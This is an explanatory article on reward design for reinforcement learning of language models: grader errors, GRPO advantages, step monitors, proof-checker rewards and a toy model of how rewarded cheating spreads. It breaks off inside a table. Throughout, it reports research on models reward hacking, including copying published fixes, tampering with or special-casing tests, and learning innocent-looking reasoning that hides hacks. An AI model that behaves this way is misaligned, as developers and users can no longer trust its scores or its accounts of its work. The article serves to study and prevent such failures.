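# Accurate reward signals in AI training and the cost of rewarding undesired behaviour

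## What a training reward is and what counts as an error in it

In reinforcement learning (RL), a model attempts tasks, a program or a person scores the attempts, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make the behaviour that led to high scores more likely. The score is the reward, and whatever assigns it is the grader. Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, first train them to predict text and then use RL to make them better at following instructions, solving mathematics problems and writing software. Developers write the tasks and graders rather than the behaviour itself, so if a grader gives high scores to something they did not want, training strengthens that too.

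### From one coding task to an update

*The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes how Alibaba's model developers build coding tasks from real changes to public software. They take a change that fixed a reported bug and separate the repair from the tests added with it. Then they return the project to its state before the repair. The model gets the bug report and the broken project, and the tests serve as the grader. A task enters training only if the tests fail on the broken project and pass once the original repair is applied. The task, its files, its tools and its grader together make up a training environment.

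The model now makes several attempts, say eight. In each one it reads files, writes out its reasoning (the chain of thought), edits code and stops. The grader runs the tests on each finished project and returns 1 if they pass and 0 if they fail. Suppose two of the eight pass. A common training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares each score with the average of the group and divides by the group's standard deviation:

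$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the score of attempt $i$, and $A_i$ is its "advantage". The average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each passing attempt gets an advantage of +1.73 and each failing one gets −0.58. The algorithm then changes the model's parameters slightly to make the text of the two passing attempts more probable and the text of the other six less probable. It repeats this on further tasks, and the small changes accumulate.

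The advantage applies to the whole attempt, so a lucky guess or an illegitimate shortcut in a passing attempt is reinforced as much as the good work around it. GRPO compares attempts only within their group, so if all eight pass or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and, as *RePO* (2025) points out, the task gives the model little to learn from. The formula also doesn't account for whether the code is correct. In *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies of grader errors, Gupta and Joshi (2026) conclude that GRPO amplifies whatever the grader accepts, including mistakes.

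### Where the scores come from

Developers can grade code by running tests on it, but they can't check helpfulness or tone that way, so people compare pairs of responses and pick the better one. Developers then train a second model, called a reward model, to predict those preferences by giving each response a single number, and use it to grade responses that no person has read. Some developers have an AI model make the comparisons instead. This is cheaper, but Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) warn in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that the reward then has the same blind spots as the judging model.

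In mathematics, an answer checker extracts the final answer and compares it with a reference. When many responses would be acceptable, as with medical advice or a web page, a model can check the response against a rubric, a written list of criteria. The Qwen Team also has an agent click through generated web pages in a browser before scoring them, and extracts training signals from the reactions of real users.

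These graders tend to err in different directions. An answer checker may reject "0.5" because the reference is "1/2", while a model acting as judge is more likely to accept a wrong solution. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) describes this difference and finds that rejection of correct answers is especially common in mathematics training. But Gupta and Joshi found that what a grader checks and who built it predict the direction of its errors better than its type does. For example, tests written by a language model err mostly by rejecting good code.

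### Intended reward, actual reward and the two errors

The intended reward is the score an attempt would get if someone judged it exactly as the developers want. The actual reward is the number the grader returns, and training uses only this number. With pass-or-fail scoring, the two differ when there is a false positive, where the grader rewards a wrong or undesired attempt, or a false negative, where it doesn't reward a right one.

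Gupta and Joshi cite measurements on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, in which a language model acting as grader accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones. In an illustrative set of 1,000 attempts, 400 of them right, a grader with those error rates would accept about 202 wrong answers and reject about 65 right ones.

| | Grader rewards it | Grader refuses it |
|---|---|---|
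| **Attempt is right (400)** | 335 | 65 false negatives |
| **Attempt is wrong (600)** | 202 false positives | 398 |

Of the 537 rewards, 202 (38%) go to wrong answers. That share depends on how often the model is right as well as on the grader. If only 100 of the 1,000 attempts were right, the same grader would give 302 of its 386 rewards (78%) to wrong answers. A rule-based checker on the same problem set had no false positives and rejected 10.4% of right answers, so with 400 right attempts it would reward 358 and miss 42.

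Both errors feed straight into the update. Go back to the eight coding attempts, and suppose a third one passes without repairing anything, because the model typed in the exact values that the tests look for. The average rises to 0.375 and all three passing attempts now get +1.29. The fake repair gets as strong a push as the real ones, and the real ones get a weaker push than before. A false negative works the other way: if the grader refuses one of the two real repairs, that repair gets −0.38 and the update makes it less likely. (How much lasting damage follows is a further calculation, in which the pattern of the errors counts for more than their rate.)

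Counting errors requires some stand-in for the intended reward. *Countdown-Code* has one built in. The model solves an arithmetic puzzle but can also alter the tests, so the researchers can compare whether the tests passed with whether the sum is correct. Ordinary tasks rarely allow such a direct comparison. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained a small coding model on a public set of Python exercises with about three tests each, then checked the rewarded programs against about 105 extra tests per exercise. The extra tests rejected 2,821 programs that the original tests had rewarded. On inspection, only 47.57% of these were demonstrably wrong, with an uncertainty range of roughly 36% to 60%. Zhang did not establish that the rest were wrong. A published error rate therefore usually measures one imperfect grader against another, stricter one, and interpreting it requires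 knowing what the second grader was.

Reward hacking means scoring well in a way the developers did not intend. The Qwen Team treats it as a special case of the false positive in which the model actively exploits a leak, for instance by fetching the original fix from the internet, whereas an ordinary false positive arises passively from tests that check too little. Most of the wrong programs in Zhang's study were ordinary false positives that appeared to be honest attempts with bugs. Wang and colleagues reserve the term "reward hacking" for cases where training raises the actual reward while the intended one gets worse.

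OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the standard early example, an agent trained to play CoastRunners. This boat-racing game awards points for hitting targets along the course and none for progress towards the finish. The researchers assumed that the score would reflect how well the agent raced. Instead, the agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, but still scored on average 20% higher than human players. The game counted every point correctly. The error was in choosing points as the reward, so checking the grader for software bugs would not have revealed it.

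### Three failures that need different repairs

In the boat race, the reward measured the result inaccurately, because the boat outscored boats that finished even though it did not finish itself. Test suites with too few tests have the same problem when they pass broken code. Fixing this kind of error requires judging results more accurately, with more tests or a different measure.

Sometimes the problem is how the model got a result, even though the result itself is good. A coding agent that looks up the original fix and copies it will submit a correct patch, so adding more tests won't catch the copying. The Qwen Team reviewed the recorded steps of one of its models on training tasks and found that it had retrieved some artefact of the solution in 4.32% of attempts. Those attempts passed 72.34% of the time, against 59.99% overall. Attempts that tampered with the test machinery passed only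 41.47% of the time. These are weak associations, but they suggest that copying helped the model earn reward in this environment and that tampering mostly did not.

Whether a copied patch counts as a grading error depends on what the developers intended to reward. The reward was correct if they wanted working code, but a false positive if they wanted a model that can debug. Gupta and Joshi make the same point about mathematics, where a correct answer reached through flawed steps is a false positive only if the reward is meant to require valid reasoning. Developers who never decide what they intend to reward cannot say what their error rate is. Those who care how the model reached its result have to inspect the steps, because the final state of the project does not show them.

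A model can also learn the wrong thing when every reward is correct. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) turned school mathematics problems into four-option questions and always put the correct answer at option A. The grader made no errors. After this training, a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, chose A 99% of the time on new questions with shuffled options and got about 26% right, roughly chance. By one automatic check, its written reasoning reached the correct number but its final choice was wrong in 29% of cases. The same model trained on shuffled options got about 67% right. Larger Qwen2.5 models mostly kept their accuracy when trained with the correct answer always at A. Because the researchers planted the pattern on purpose, the experiment shows that this can happen, but not how often it does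 in ordinary training.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this goal misgeneralisation, and distinguishes it from goal misspecification, where the stated goal is itself a poor proxy. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) gives a less artificial example. If every training label is correct, a model could do equally well by learning to give the correct label or by learning to give the label the human engineer would give. The two differ only in cases where the engineer would be fooled. Auditing the labels cannot expose this problem, because none of them is wrong, so the training tasks have to include cases where the two differ.

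### Reward reinforces behaviour; it need not become the goal

In the kind of RL set out above, reward is a number that enters the update after the attempt is over, and it strengthens the computations that led to it. If a trainer rewards a robot for putting rubbish in a bin, the updates strengthen recognising rubbish, picking it up and dropping it in. They strengthen thoughts about reward only if such thoughts helped produce the behaviour. Turner (2022) therefore argues, in *Reward is not the optimization target*, that saying an agent wants reward misdescribes the process. The same objection applies to saying that the boat agent wanted points. OpenAI's own post comes close to this when it describes an agent that puts acquiring reward ahead of other measures of success.

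Turner calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it reliably chooses getting reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting reward. He denies that training for high reward must produce such an agent, because selecting for reward selects equally for everything that goes along with it. If the goal in a training maze is the only red object, training favours an agent that seeks red objects exactly as much as one that seeks reward.

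The option-A experiment fits this reading. Mishra and colleagues gave the trained model a question with one harmful option and one honest one, with no reward at stake. The model picked the harmful option in 84% of samples when that option was in position A and in none when it was in position B. The experiment used only one prompt and one small model, but the result looks much more like a reinforced habit than pursuit of a score.

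In *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels*, Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner had a model write code under instructions that encouraged special-casing the tests, threw away every solution that did so, and trained on the 146 clean ones without those instructions. Even so, some models then hacked more than before. Turner's explanation is that the training reinforced the reasoning along with the answers: about a third of the retained reasoning traces stated an intention to pass the tests. The models were trained to imitate selected examples instead of with RL, and those that already hacked a great deal hacked less afterwards. Training on the answers alone would test Turner's explanation directly, and the researchers agreed that this would be valuable.

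Turner limits his claim to one family of algorithms, and he says that he had not analysed what changes when RL starts from a pretrained language model. Such a model has already been trained on text about rewards and graders, so it may produce thoughts about the grader from its first attempt, and RL could then reinforce them. The claim is also disputed. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a forum question prompted by the essay, records the objection of the writer known as gwern that reward is the target for a broad range of RL algorithms. On either view, one cannot infer a model's aims from its reward function. Two things to look for in a trained model are reward-seeking, where the model works out what the grader rewards and acts on that even against instructions, and emergent misalignment, which is broad harmful behaviour after training on something narrow.

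Anyone responsible for a set of training environments therefore has to decide what to reward, including whether to reward only the result or also how the model reached it. They have to find errors in the reward, which a rising training score will not reveal and may even hide. They also have to judge how much accuracy is worth the money, computing time and expert attention that better graders require.

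## Choosing what the reward should measure

A developer designing a reward can grade the result or the steps that led to it. The grader can be a fixed test or a judging model, and it can base the reward on human approval or on checkable facts. Every option leaves some of what the developer wants unmeasured, and training can reinforce behaviour that exploits this gap.

*The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team's account of its rewards for coding agents, compares graders on three qualities. Scalability is whether developers can afford to score as many attempts as training needs. Faithfulness is how much of the user's intention the score reflects. Robustness is whether the score stays faithful across varied and adversarial inputs, including attempts by a model that is being trained to score higher.

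According to the Qwen Team, most graders have two of three properties: scalability, faithfulness and robustness. Unit tests, short programs that each check one piece of behaviour, scale well and are fairly robust, but they check only a small part of what the user wanted. Judging models also scale well and can assess much more, but a stronger model learns to exploit them. Expert reviewers are faithful and robust, but they cannot read every attempt in a large training run.

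| What assigns the reward | What it measures | What it misses | Undesired behaviour it can reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed tests | Whether the final code works on chosen inputs | Other inputs, code quality, how the model got there | Special-casing the tests, copying a published fix |
| A monitor of the steps | Whether the record shows a listed shortcut | Shortcuts nobody has listed | Shortcuts that leave no recognisable trace |
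| A judging model with a rubric | How well the work appears to meet written criteria | Behaviour the judge does not observe | Longer or more impressive-looking work |
| A learned reward model | Resemblance to responses that people preferred | Cases unlike its training comparisons | Features that merely accompany quality |
| Users' reactions | Whether the user objected | Faults the user has not noticed | Work that only looks finished |
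| A formal proof checker | Whether code meets a written specification on every input | Whatever the specification omits | Code that meets the specification but not the need |

### Tests, with a monitor for the steps

Tests can't detect when a model has copied a published repair. To prevent such copying, the Qwen Team had already deleted later changes from the project histories and cut off network access for tasks that didn't need it. The remaining shortcuts depended on what the model searched for, and the team added a monitor to catch them during RL.

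The system logs each attempt's commands, network accesses, version-control operations, opened files and edits. The monitor compares this log with a list of patterns, such as searching for the original change or opening a page that shows the finished fix, and a match reduces the reward. After each stretch of training, a reviewing agent reads a sample of recent attempts, mostly ones that passed the tests or triggered the monitor. Shortcuts that recur go onto the list.

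The team measured the effect on three versions of SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software bugs. On average, the share of attempts that passed the tests but triggered the monitor fell from 28.57% to 0.56%, while the share that passed without triggering it rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. The total pass rate therefore fell from about 69% to 61%, so anyone comparing the two models by tests alone would have preferred the one that took more shortcuts.

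The monitor that counts shortcuts here is the same kind as the one used in training. It marks any shortcut it can't detect as clean, and a model trained against it may have learned some of these shortcuts. A human review of the "clean" passes, or a monitor built differently, would give a better estimate. A pattern list can also penalise legitimate research, such as reading a library's documentation.

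Tests are also unreliable when they don't match the instructions. Some of the team's tasks had tests that checked something unrelated to the request, or that required reproducing a typo from the original code. A model that follows the instructions will fail those tests, which is one reason to audit test suites before training.

### Rubrics for web pages

The code for a web page can run without errors and still produce a page that looks broken or doesn't respond to clicks. For this kind of work, the Qwen Team gave a judging model the source code, screenshots and a checklist. The checklists averaged 26 items per task, and more than a third of them were about whether the page worked.

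On 671 tasks, the judge's ranking of eight models correlated with the human ranking at 0.81 to 0.905, where 1 would mean an identical order. Stricter instructions lowered the scores but did not change the ranking. The judge agreed with humans on only 34% to 41% of 15,698 individual head-to-head comparisons, though ties may explain part of the disagreement. Agreement on individual comparisons matters more for training because RL methods such as GRPO compare attempts at the same task, and a judge can rank eight models correctly on average while giving very noisy scores to single attempts.

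When the team used static judges like these as the reward, models wrote more and more styling and scripting code, which raised the score. The team replaced them with an interactive judge. A planning model lists all the clicks, key presses and form entries to try, and a real browser carries them out and records what happens. The judging model then scores the recording and the code against the checklist. Models trained with this judge got higher test scores than those trained with the static ones, and their code did not keep getting longer. The team also used the interactive judge to choose the best of four outputs for further training, and the model's score in an internal human evaluation then rose from 78 to 84. Because the plan is complete before the first click, the judge cannot add steps to check something odd that appears halfway through.

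### Users' reactions

A user's reaction is usually a better guide to what they wanted than any test suite. The Qwen Team collected records of senior engineers at the company using a coding assistant, and had a language model label each exchange based on the user's reply. A reply such as "No, revert it" is negative, and asking for the same thing in different words also suggests rejection. Going straight on to a new requirement suggests approval. The model also recorded whether each complaint was fair, since users are sometimes wrong.

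The data contained 535,737 labelled exchanges. Excluding opening requests, 76.6% were neutral, 20.0% negative and only 3.5% positive, so users' reactions indicated failure far more often than success. In a simple version of the training, discarding the negative exchanges lowered the average benchmark score from 41.8% to 37.2%, whereas reducing their weight raised it slightly, to 44.4%. Rejected exchanges evidently contain a good deal of competent work.

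The team's preferred method trains the model so that the text of well-received exchanges becomes more likely and the text of badly received ones less likely, while neutral ones are imitated as usual. Compared with imitating all exchanges equally, it raised the score on SWE-bench Verified from 54.2% to 59.8% and on an internal bug-fixing benchmark from 14.8% to 28.1%.

Users don't complain about faults they haven't noticed. If a model falsely claims to have fixed a bug and the user believes it, the user reacts as they would to a real fix. The benchmark gains show that the trained model fixes more bugs, but not whether it also became better at appearing to have finished. To avoid a known danger, the team did not train a reward model on the reactions, because it expected a stronger coding model to exploit such a summary of what users want. A language model still interprets the reactions to produce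 the training data, however, so its misreadings become training errors.

### An agent that evaluates whole projects

Some tasks require a model to build an entire software project from a written description. Checking the project properly can take hundreds of tests, and different designs fail in different places. The Qwen Team therefore built an evaluator agent that turns the description into a checklist, inspects the project and gives an overall score. To test the evaluator, the team compared its scores with test results for up to four solutions, from various models, to each of 104 tasks that already had test suites.

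At first, the evaluator read the code without running it, so it passed projects that looked plausible but were broken. Later it tested single functions and missed that some projects could not start. Sometimes it repaired bugs before scoring or dismissed failing tests. Successive changes to its instructions raised the share of tasks in which it picked the best solution from 57.9% to 67.4%, but adding more detailed prohibitions then lowered it to 59.6%. Even the best model tried as the evaluator, Claude Opus 4.7, reached only 70.4%.

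How much that matters depends on what the scores are for. Developers who use them to filter training examples mainly need to keep bad solutions out, and can lose some good ones if they have plenty. RL needs scores that rank the attempts correctly and differ enough from one another. A model that is better at one of these tasks can be worse at the other. DeepSeek V4 Pro picked the best solution less often than Qwen 3.7 Plus (54.5% against 67.3%), but the solutions it scored 8 or higher did slightly better on the tests than those Qwen scored 8 or higher.

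The team used the evaluator to filter training data. A model that scored 11.41 before training reached 23.52 after training on 9,139 attempts the evaluator had approved, about two points higher than with the same number picked at random (21.61). Training for longer on all 19,050 attempts, without the evaluator, gave 24.75. None of these runs used the evaluator as an RL reward, which would have given the model a chance to learn the evaluator's weaknesses.

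### Whether any fixed reward stays effective

The Qwen Team concludes from these four cases that no fixed reward function can stay effective as models become more capable. It argues that every grader only approximates what people want, and that training exposes the places where the two differ. Developers therefore have to keep rebuilding the grader alongside the model.

The coding experiment supports part of this. In the run without a monitor, the pass rate could stay high while the share of clean passes dropped sharply late in training, so a fixed test suite became a worse reward as the model learned. But the experiment compared a run without a monitor to one with a monitor that the team kept updating, so it doesn't show whether the updates were necessary. Testing that would require the same training with the list of patterns frozen at the start.

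In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), researchers gathered examples of the exploits that a model had found in training. They turned these into about 15,000 new comparisons, added them to the original 30,000 or so, and retrained the reward model. This did not fix the problem. As before, scores on MindEval, a separate benchmark, rose at first and then fell while the reward kept climbing.

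This can happen even when every preference label is correct. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) describes reward models that were trained on preferences derived from a known "true" reward and then used to pick the highest-scoring of several responses. Even with correct labels, the true reward of the chosen response could rise and then fall as the number of responses grew. The effect was stronger when the labels contained errors and when the reward model had less data. A reward model's scores are less reliable for responses unlike those in its training data, and picking the highest score favours responses that were scored too high.

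Both studies concern graders that only approximate quality, but a claim about every fixed reward must also hold for strict graders such as formal verifiers and executable tests. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026) ranks the available kinds of checking with formal verifiers at the top, then executable tests and physical experiments, and human judgement and models' opinions at the bottom. The Qwen Team orders its own graders almost the opposite way, from tests to open-ended evaluation, because each step captures more of what the user wants while becoming harder to check mechanically.

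### Formal proof as a reward

A program verifier tries to prove that code meets a specification for every input, not just the ones a test tries. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) bases its reward on such a verifier. One of its examples is a search for a value in a list. The specification requires that the returned position lie between zero and the length of the list, that the value be at that position if the position is less than the length, and that the value appear nowhere earlier. The model writes the code along with annotations that help the verifier, such as facts that hold on every pass through a loop. The verifier splits the problem into proof obligations and lists those it could not prove.

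To get a signal from tasks where every attempt fails, Ma and colleagues give partial credit:

$$\Omega = \frac{\sum_c w_c r_c}{\sum_c w_c}, \qquad r_c = \frac{\max(0, N_c - e_c)}{N_c}$$

For each category $c$ of obligation, $N_c$ is the number the task requires, $e_c$ is the number of failures and $w_c$ is a weight. Suppose a task has three obligations about the final result, with weight 1, and two about staying inside the list, with weight 0.5. An attempt that fails only one of the first three scores (2/3 + 0.5)/1.5, or about 0.78. The researchers fix $N_c$ in advance because otherwise a model could raise its score by setting itself trivial things to prove.

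A complete, honest proof earns a bonus of 2. An honest partial proof scores 0 to 1, always more than an attempt that cheats. Two checks guard against cheating. An attempt that alters the specification scores between −1 and 0, and one that makes the verifier assume what it should prove scores −2 or less.

With this reward, a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model improved from solving 66.1% of unseen tasks to 93.5% on DafnyBench, a benchmark of programs in the verification language Dafny. The same training with a pass-or-fail reward reached 71.0%. When the code was provided and the model only had to write the proof, partial credit made little difference (76.7% against 75.2%). The gains in code generation were also smaller for smaller models; a 14-billion-parameter model improved from 41.8% to 50.0%. Ma and colleagues report the checkpoint from each run that scored best on the test tasks, which inflates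 all of these figures somewhat.

This is the best case against the Qwen Team's claim. If the verifier is sound, a proof that code meets a given specification stays valid however capable the model becomes. Even so, the verifier could not serve as the reward alone, since a model can change what is being proved, and the researchers had to block the ways of doing that. An exact reward can also stop being useful for training while remaining correct. On SWE-Proof, a second benchmark based on real Python projects, the trained model verified every unseen program it had to write, and a model learns nothing more from tasks it always solves. The Qwen Team also counts this saturation as a failure of fixed rewards, but it is much less dangerous than a reward that starts to reinforce bad behaviour, because it only wastes computing time.

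A proof can't show that the specification is the right one. The three clauses for the search don't cover speed, memory use or readability, so a slow and unreadable program can earn the full reward. Both benchmarks supply the specification with the task. Its median length is 16 lines on DafnyBench and 117 on SWE-Proof, which gives some idea of the work involved in writing one for real software. Letting the model write the specification brings back the original problem. Ma and colleagues cite studies in which models asked for both code and specification produced weakened specifications.

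On SWE-Proof, the proof covers a separate program that models the required behaviour, not the project itself. In another experiment, the model had to both write that program and repair the real project. At the start of this training, 76.1% of the programs verified but only 59.6% of the repairs passed the project's hidden tests, so at least 16.5% of attempts had a valid proof but a failing repair. These rates peaked at 88.1% and 72.5% during training. The reward for the repairs came from tests, which can miss errors. Nobody knows how to write a specification that a verifier could use for tone, helpfulness or good medical advice.

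### When every outcome label is correct

Even a perfect check of outcomes does not grade the reasoning behind them. Because of this, Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner, in *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels*, were able to make some models hack more by training them only on solutions without hacks.

The researchers used short programming exercises that showed the tests in the prompt, with one wrong test in each exercise. A model could pass all the tests only by writing code that gave the wrong answer on that test's input. When told to pass the tests, by special-casing if necessary, or get no reward, GPT-4o-mini did this in 28% of its responses. The researchers sampled ten responses per exercise to find honest ones and used a judging model to remove any remaining hacks. They then checked many of the rest by hand and removed two or three that the judge had missed. They used the remaining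 146 examples for training, without the instruction.

After this training, GPT-4o-mini hacked significantly more on new exercises of the same kind, whereas training on the same examples with the instruction left in place made it hack less. The researchers report that their clean examples produced nearly as much hacking as ordinary training on only hacks. This comparison is less alarming than it sounds because the ordinary training kept the instruction in its prompts, so, as one commenter objected, the model may have learned to hack when told to rather than by default. Training on hacks with the instruction deleted had the largest effect.

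One exercise asks for the smallest of three numbers, and its faulty test gives 20 as the minimum of 10, 20 and 0. In its reasoning, the model spotted the mistake, considered adding a workaround to satisfy the test, and then wrote the correct function. A grader who labels only outcomes would have to call this honest. According to Turner, the model also learned to think of a workaround, and to do so without the instruction. The model mentioned the tests in half of the 146 reasoning traces and identified one as wrong in a fifth of them.

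Another possible explanation is subliminal learning, in which a model picks up traits from another model's output even when the text shows no sign of them. This seems to work mainly between copies of the same model, so it can't fully explain why GPT-4o also hacked more after training on GPT-4o-mini's examples. Another commenter suggested that the filter removes exercises where the model would naturally hack and keeps those where it talks about hacking without doing it. Taking the best of ten responses reduces that bias but may not remove it.

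The researchers say that this mechanism is almost certainly not why today's leading models hack, and they tested it only on these exercises and a multiple-choice version of them. The result still gives reward designers a reason to examine the reasoning behind rewarded attempts. Scoring that reasoning directly is risky, because a model may learn to write innocent-looking reasoning and hack anyway. Another option is to change the instructions, as inoculation prompting does.

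How often a model hacks can also change without any reward. Anthropic trained models on synthetic documents about reward hacking and found that most of the change came within the first 64 training steps, or about 59 million tokens. Anthropic names the large volume of text on one subject as a key limitation. Still, when a trained model hacks, its developers cannot assume that one of their graders rewarded it for hacking.

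## Working out which reward errors will change behaviour

A grader's overall error rate isn't enough to predict whether its errors will change what a model learns. Even with many random errors, the model usually still learns the intended behaviour, but more slowly. If the errors favour another behaviour the model can learn, though, training can replace the intended behaviour with that one, even when the grader is right more than 90% of the time.

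### Random errors

Suppose that a grader's mistakes depend only on whether an attempt is right. It rewards a wrong attempt with probability $a$ (the false-positive rate) and refuses a right one with probability $b$ (the false-negative rate). A right attempt then earns $1-b$ on average and a wrong one earns $a$, so the gap between them is

$$(1-b) - a = 1 - a - b$$

With $a = 0.05$ and $b = 0.20$, right attempts earn 0.80 and wrong ones earn 0.05, so the gap is 0.75 instead of 1. RL strengthens attempts that score better than others, so it still favours right attempts, but only about three quarters as strongly. By this rough estimate, training needs about a third more steps to make the same progress. If the gap is zero, the reward carries no information about which attempts are right, and if it is negative, training favours the wrong ones.

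This is why a grader that looks poor can still be usable. The error-prone language model that graded MATH-500 answers rewards right answers 84% of the time and wrong ones 34% of the time, a gap of 0.50. If few attempts are right, most of its rewards go to wrong answers, but the average update still favours right answers because each is more likely to be rewarded than a wrong one.

In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) derive this result for GRPO. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, so the difference in advantage between right and wrong attempts is the gap divided by that deviation. The sign still depends only on the gap. To test this, they trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, on 10,239 Python problems and flipped the test results at random. The model solved about 12.8% of unseen problems before training. After 1,410 steps, averaged over five runs, it solved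 the following shares:

| Gap | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Unseen problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

Rad and colleagues conclude that noise changes the rate of learning but not its "fate", as long as the gap is positive. Their experiment supports the claim about the direction of learning better than the claim about its final result, because none of the noisy runs caught up with the clean one. The researchers leave open where longer runs would have ended.

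Gupta and Joshi's derivation also contains an exception. Many developers add a penalty for moving too far from the starting model, known as a KL penalty. Training then settles where the pull of the reward balances the penalty. A smaller gap weakens that pull, so the noisier grader leaves the model at a lower final accuracy however long training continues. They use this to explain why El Mansouri and colleagues, who trained with such a penalty and a fixed budget, lost between 0.2 and 30.7 points to random flips.

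In the two rows with a gap of 0.3, false positives appear to do more harm than false negatives. Dividing by the standard deviation may explain part of the difference. At the start, when about 13% of attempts were right, accepting 70% of the wrong ones gave the rewards a standard deviation of about 0.44, compared with 0.19 when the grader rejected 70% of the right ones. The same gap therefore produced a smaller difference in advantage with false positives. For a model that is mostly right, this effect would be reversed.

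### The pattern of random errors also matters

In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems with three tests each. In their main experiment, they picked groups of attempts at random and inverted every test result in those groups. They then scored the trained model on 90 other problems, using the true test results.

The model trained without noise averaged 0.890. Inverting up to 20% of groups lowered the average by less than one point, inverting 30% lowered it by about two, and inverting 40% lowered it substantially. These estimates are imprecise because there were few problems and only three to six runs per setting. At 20%, the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8, so the experiment doesn't establish that 20% noise is safe.

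Inverting a whole group is also a mild kind of noise. It reverses all the advantages in the group together, so if it happens with probability $p$, the average advantage is $(1-2p)$ times the clean one and the ranking of attempts stays the same on average. Flipping single attempts scrambles the ranking within the group. With the same 10% error rate in each case, the best score was 0.891 when the researchers inverted whole groups, 0.864 when they inverted single attempts and 0.854 when they flipped individual test results, compared with 0.900 without noise.

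Models also differ in how much reward error they tolerate. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which Lv and colleagues inverted the rewards on 40% of questions. Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.02% on MATH-500, compared with 75.85% without noise. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% were inverted, although the gap was then 0.4 and the formula predicts slower learning rather than collapse.

In all of these experiments, the model could affect the chance of a reward error only by answering correctly or incorrectly. Plesner and colleagues drew new errors each time a problem came up, so the reward had no lasting weakness for the model to exploit.

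### A cheat that the grader always rewards

Now suppose some errors depend on what the model does. On one task, a model succeeds honestly in 30% of attempts, fails in 69% and cheats in 1%. The grader wrongly rejects a fifth of honest successes, so these earn 0.8 on average. Failures earn 0 and cheating always earns 1.

At the start, this grader judges 93% of attempts correctly. Of all attempts, 24% are honest successes that it rewards and 69% are failures that it refuses. It accepts one in seventy of the attempts it should refuse, a false-positive rate of 1.4%, and its gap is 0.79. By that measure, it is slightly better than the grader with random errors of 5% and 20%.

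To see what training does, assume that each behaviour's share grows in proportion to $\exp(s \times \text{reward})$, where $s$ is the amount of training so far, and that the shares always add up to 100%:

$$p_i(s) = \frac{p_i(0)\,e^{s r_i}}{\sum_j p_j(0)\,e^{s r_j}}$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of behaviour $i$ and $r_i$ is its average reward. This gives:

| Training, $s$ | Honest success | Failure | Cheating | Average reward | Grader accuracy |
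|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 69% | 1% | 0.25 | 93% |
| 5 | 88% | 4% | 8% | 0.79 | 74% |
| 10 | 80% | <0.1% | 20% | 0.84 | 64% |
| 17 | 50% | <0.1% | 50% | 0.90 | 40% |
| 30 | 7% | <0.1% | 93% | 0.99 | 6% |

Cheating overtakes honest success when $0.01e^{s} = 0.30e^{0.8s}$, which gives $s = \ln(30)/0.2$, or about 17. Training looks successful until then, but honest success peaks at about 89% near $s = 5.6$ and then falls while the average reward keeps rising. The grader's rules stay the same throughout, but its accuracy falls sharply because the model produces more and more of the attempts that the grader gets wrong.

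Of the two possible repairs, the one that corrects fewer grading errors works better. If the developers remove the false negatives, they correct six of every seven initial errors. Honest success then also earns 1 and keeps its initial lead of 30 to 1 over cheating, so cheating levels off near 3%. If they instead stop rewarding cheating, they correct only one in seven, but cheating disappears along with the failures.

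Making cheating rarer at the start of training gives only limited protection. If cheating started at 0.01% instead of 1%, it would overtake honest success at $s \approx 40$, so making it a hundred times rarer only a little more than doubles the training needed for it to do so. If the model never cheats, this process has no cheating to reinforce.

This is an illustration, not a forecast. It assumes three fixed behaviours on one task, constant average rewards, a grader that nobody repairs and no penalty for moving away from the starting model. Rad and colleagues derive the growth rule for an idealised update that limits how far each step moves the model. Under plain GRPO, growth also depends on how common a behaviour already is, so rare cheating would spread more slowly than in the table.

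The example also assumes that training can select honest success directly, but on a hard task the model may only be able to try. If it succeeds in 30% of its honest attempts and training can't improve that rate, trying earns an average reward of only about 0.24. Cheating then overtakes trying at $s \approx 6$, and removing the false negatives raises this threshold only to about 6.6. A better answer checker would therefore do little to prevent cheating on tasks that the model mostly fails. Similarly, Gupta and Joshi report that when models could overwrite their own grader, they succeeded in hacking it most readily where legitimate reward was scarce.

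### Experiments with planted errors

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, added specific errors to an otherwise exact grader. They used long sums of decimal numbers because a program can check the answers perfectly, so they could track both the reward used in training and the correct reward. They trained two models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, for up to 500 steps of 256 attempts each. Both started at about 20% correct and reached about 90% with the error-free grader.

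| Planted error | What the models learned to do | Effect on true accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random flips | No particular habit | Mostly a delay |
| Refuses answers in a common format | Drop the format | Delay |
| Refuses answers in English | Avoid English or confuse the language detector | Longer delay |
| Accepts answers close to the right one | Give approximate answers | Plateau |
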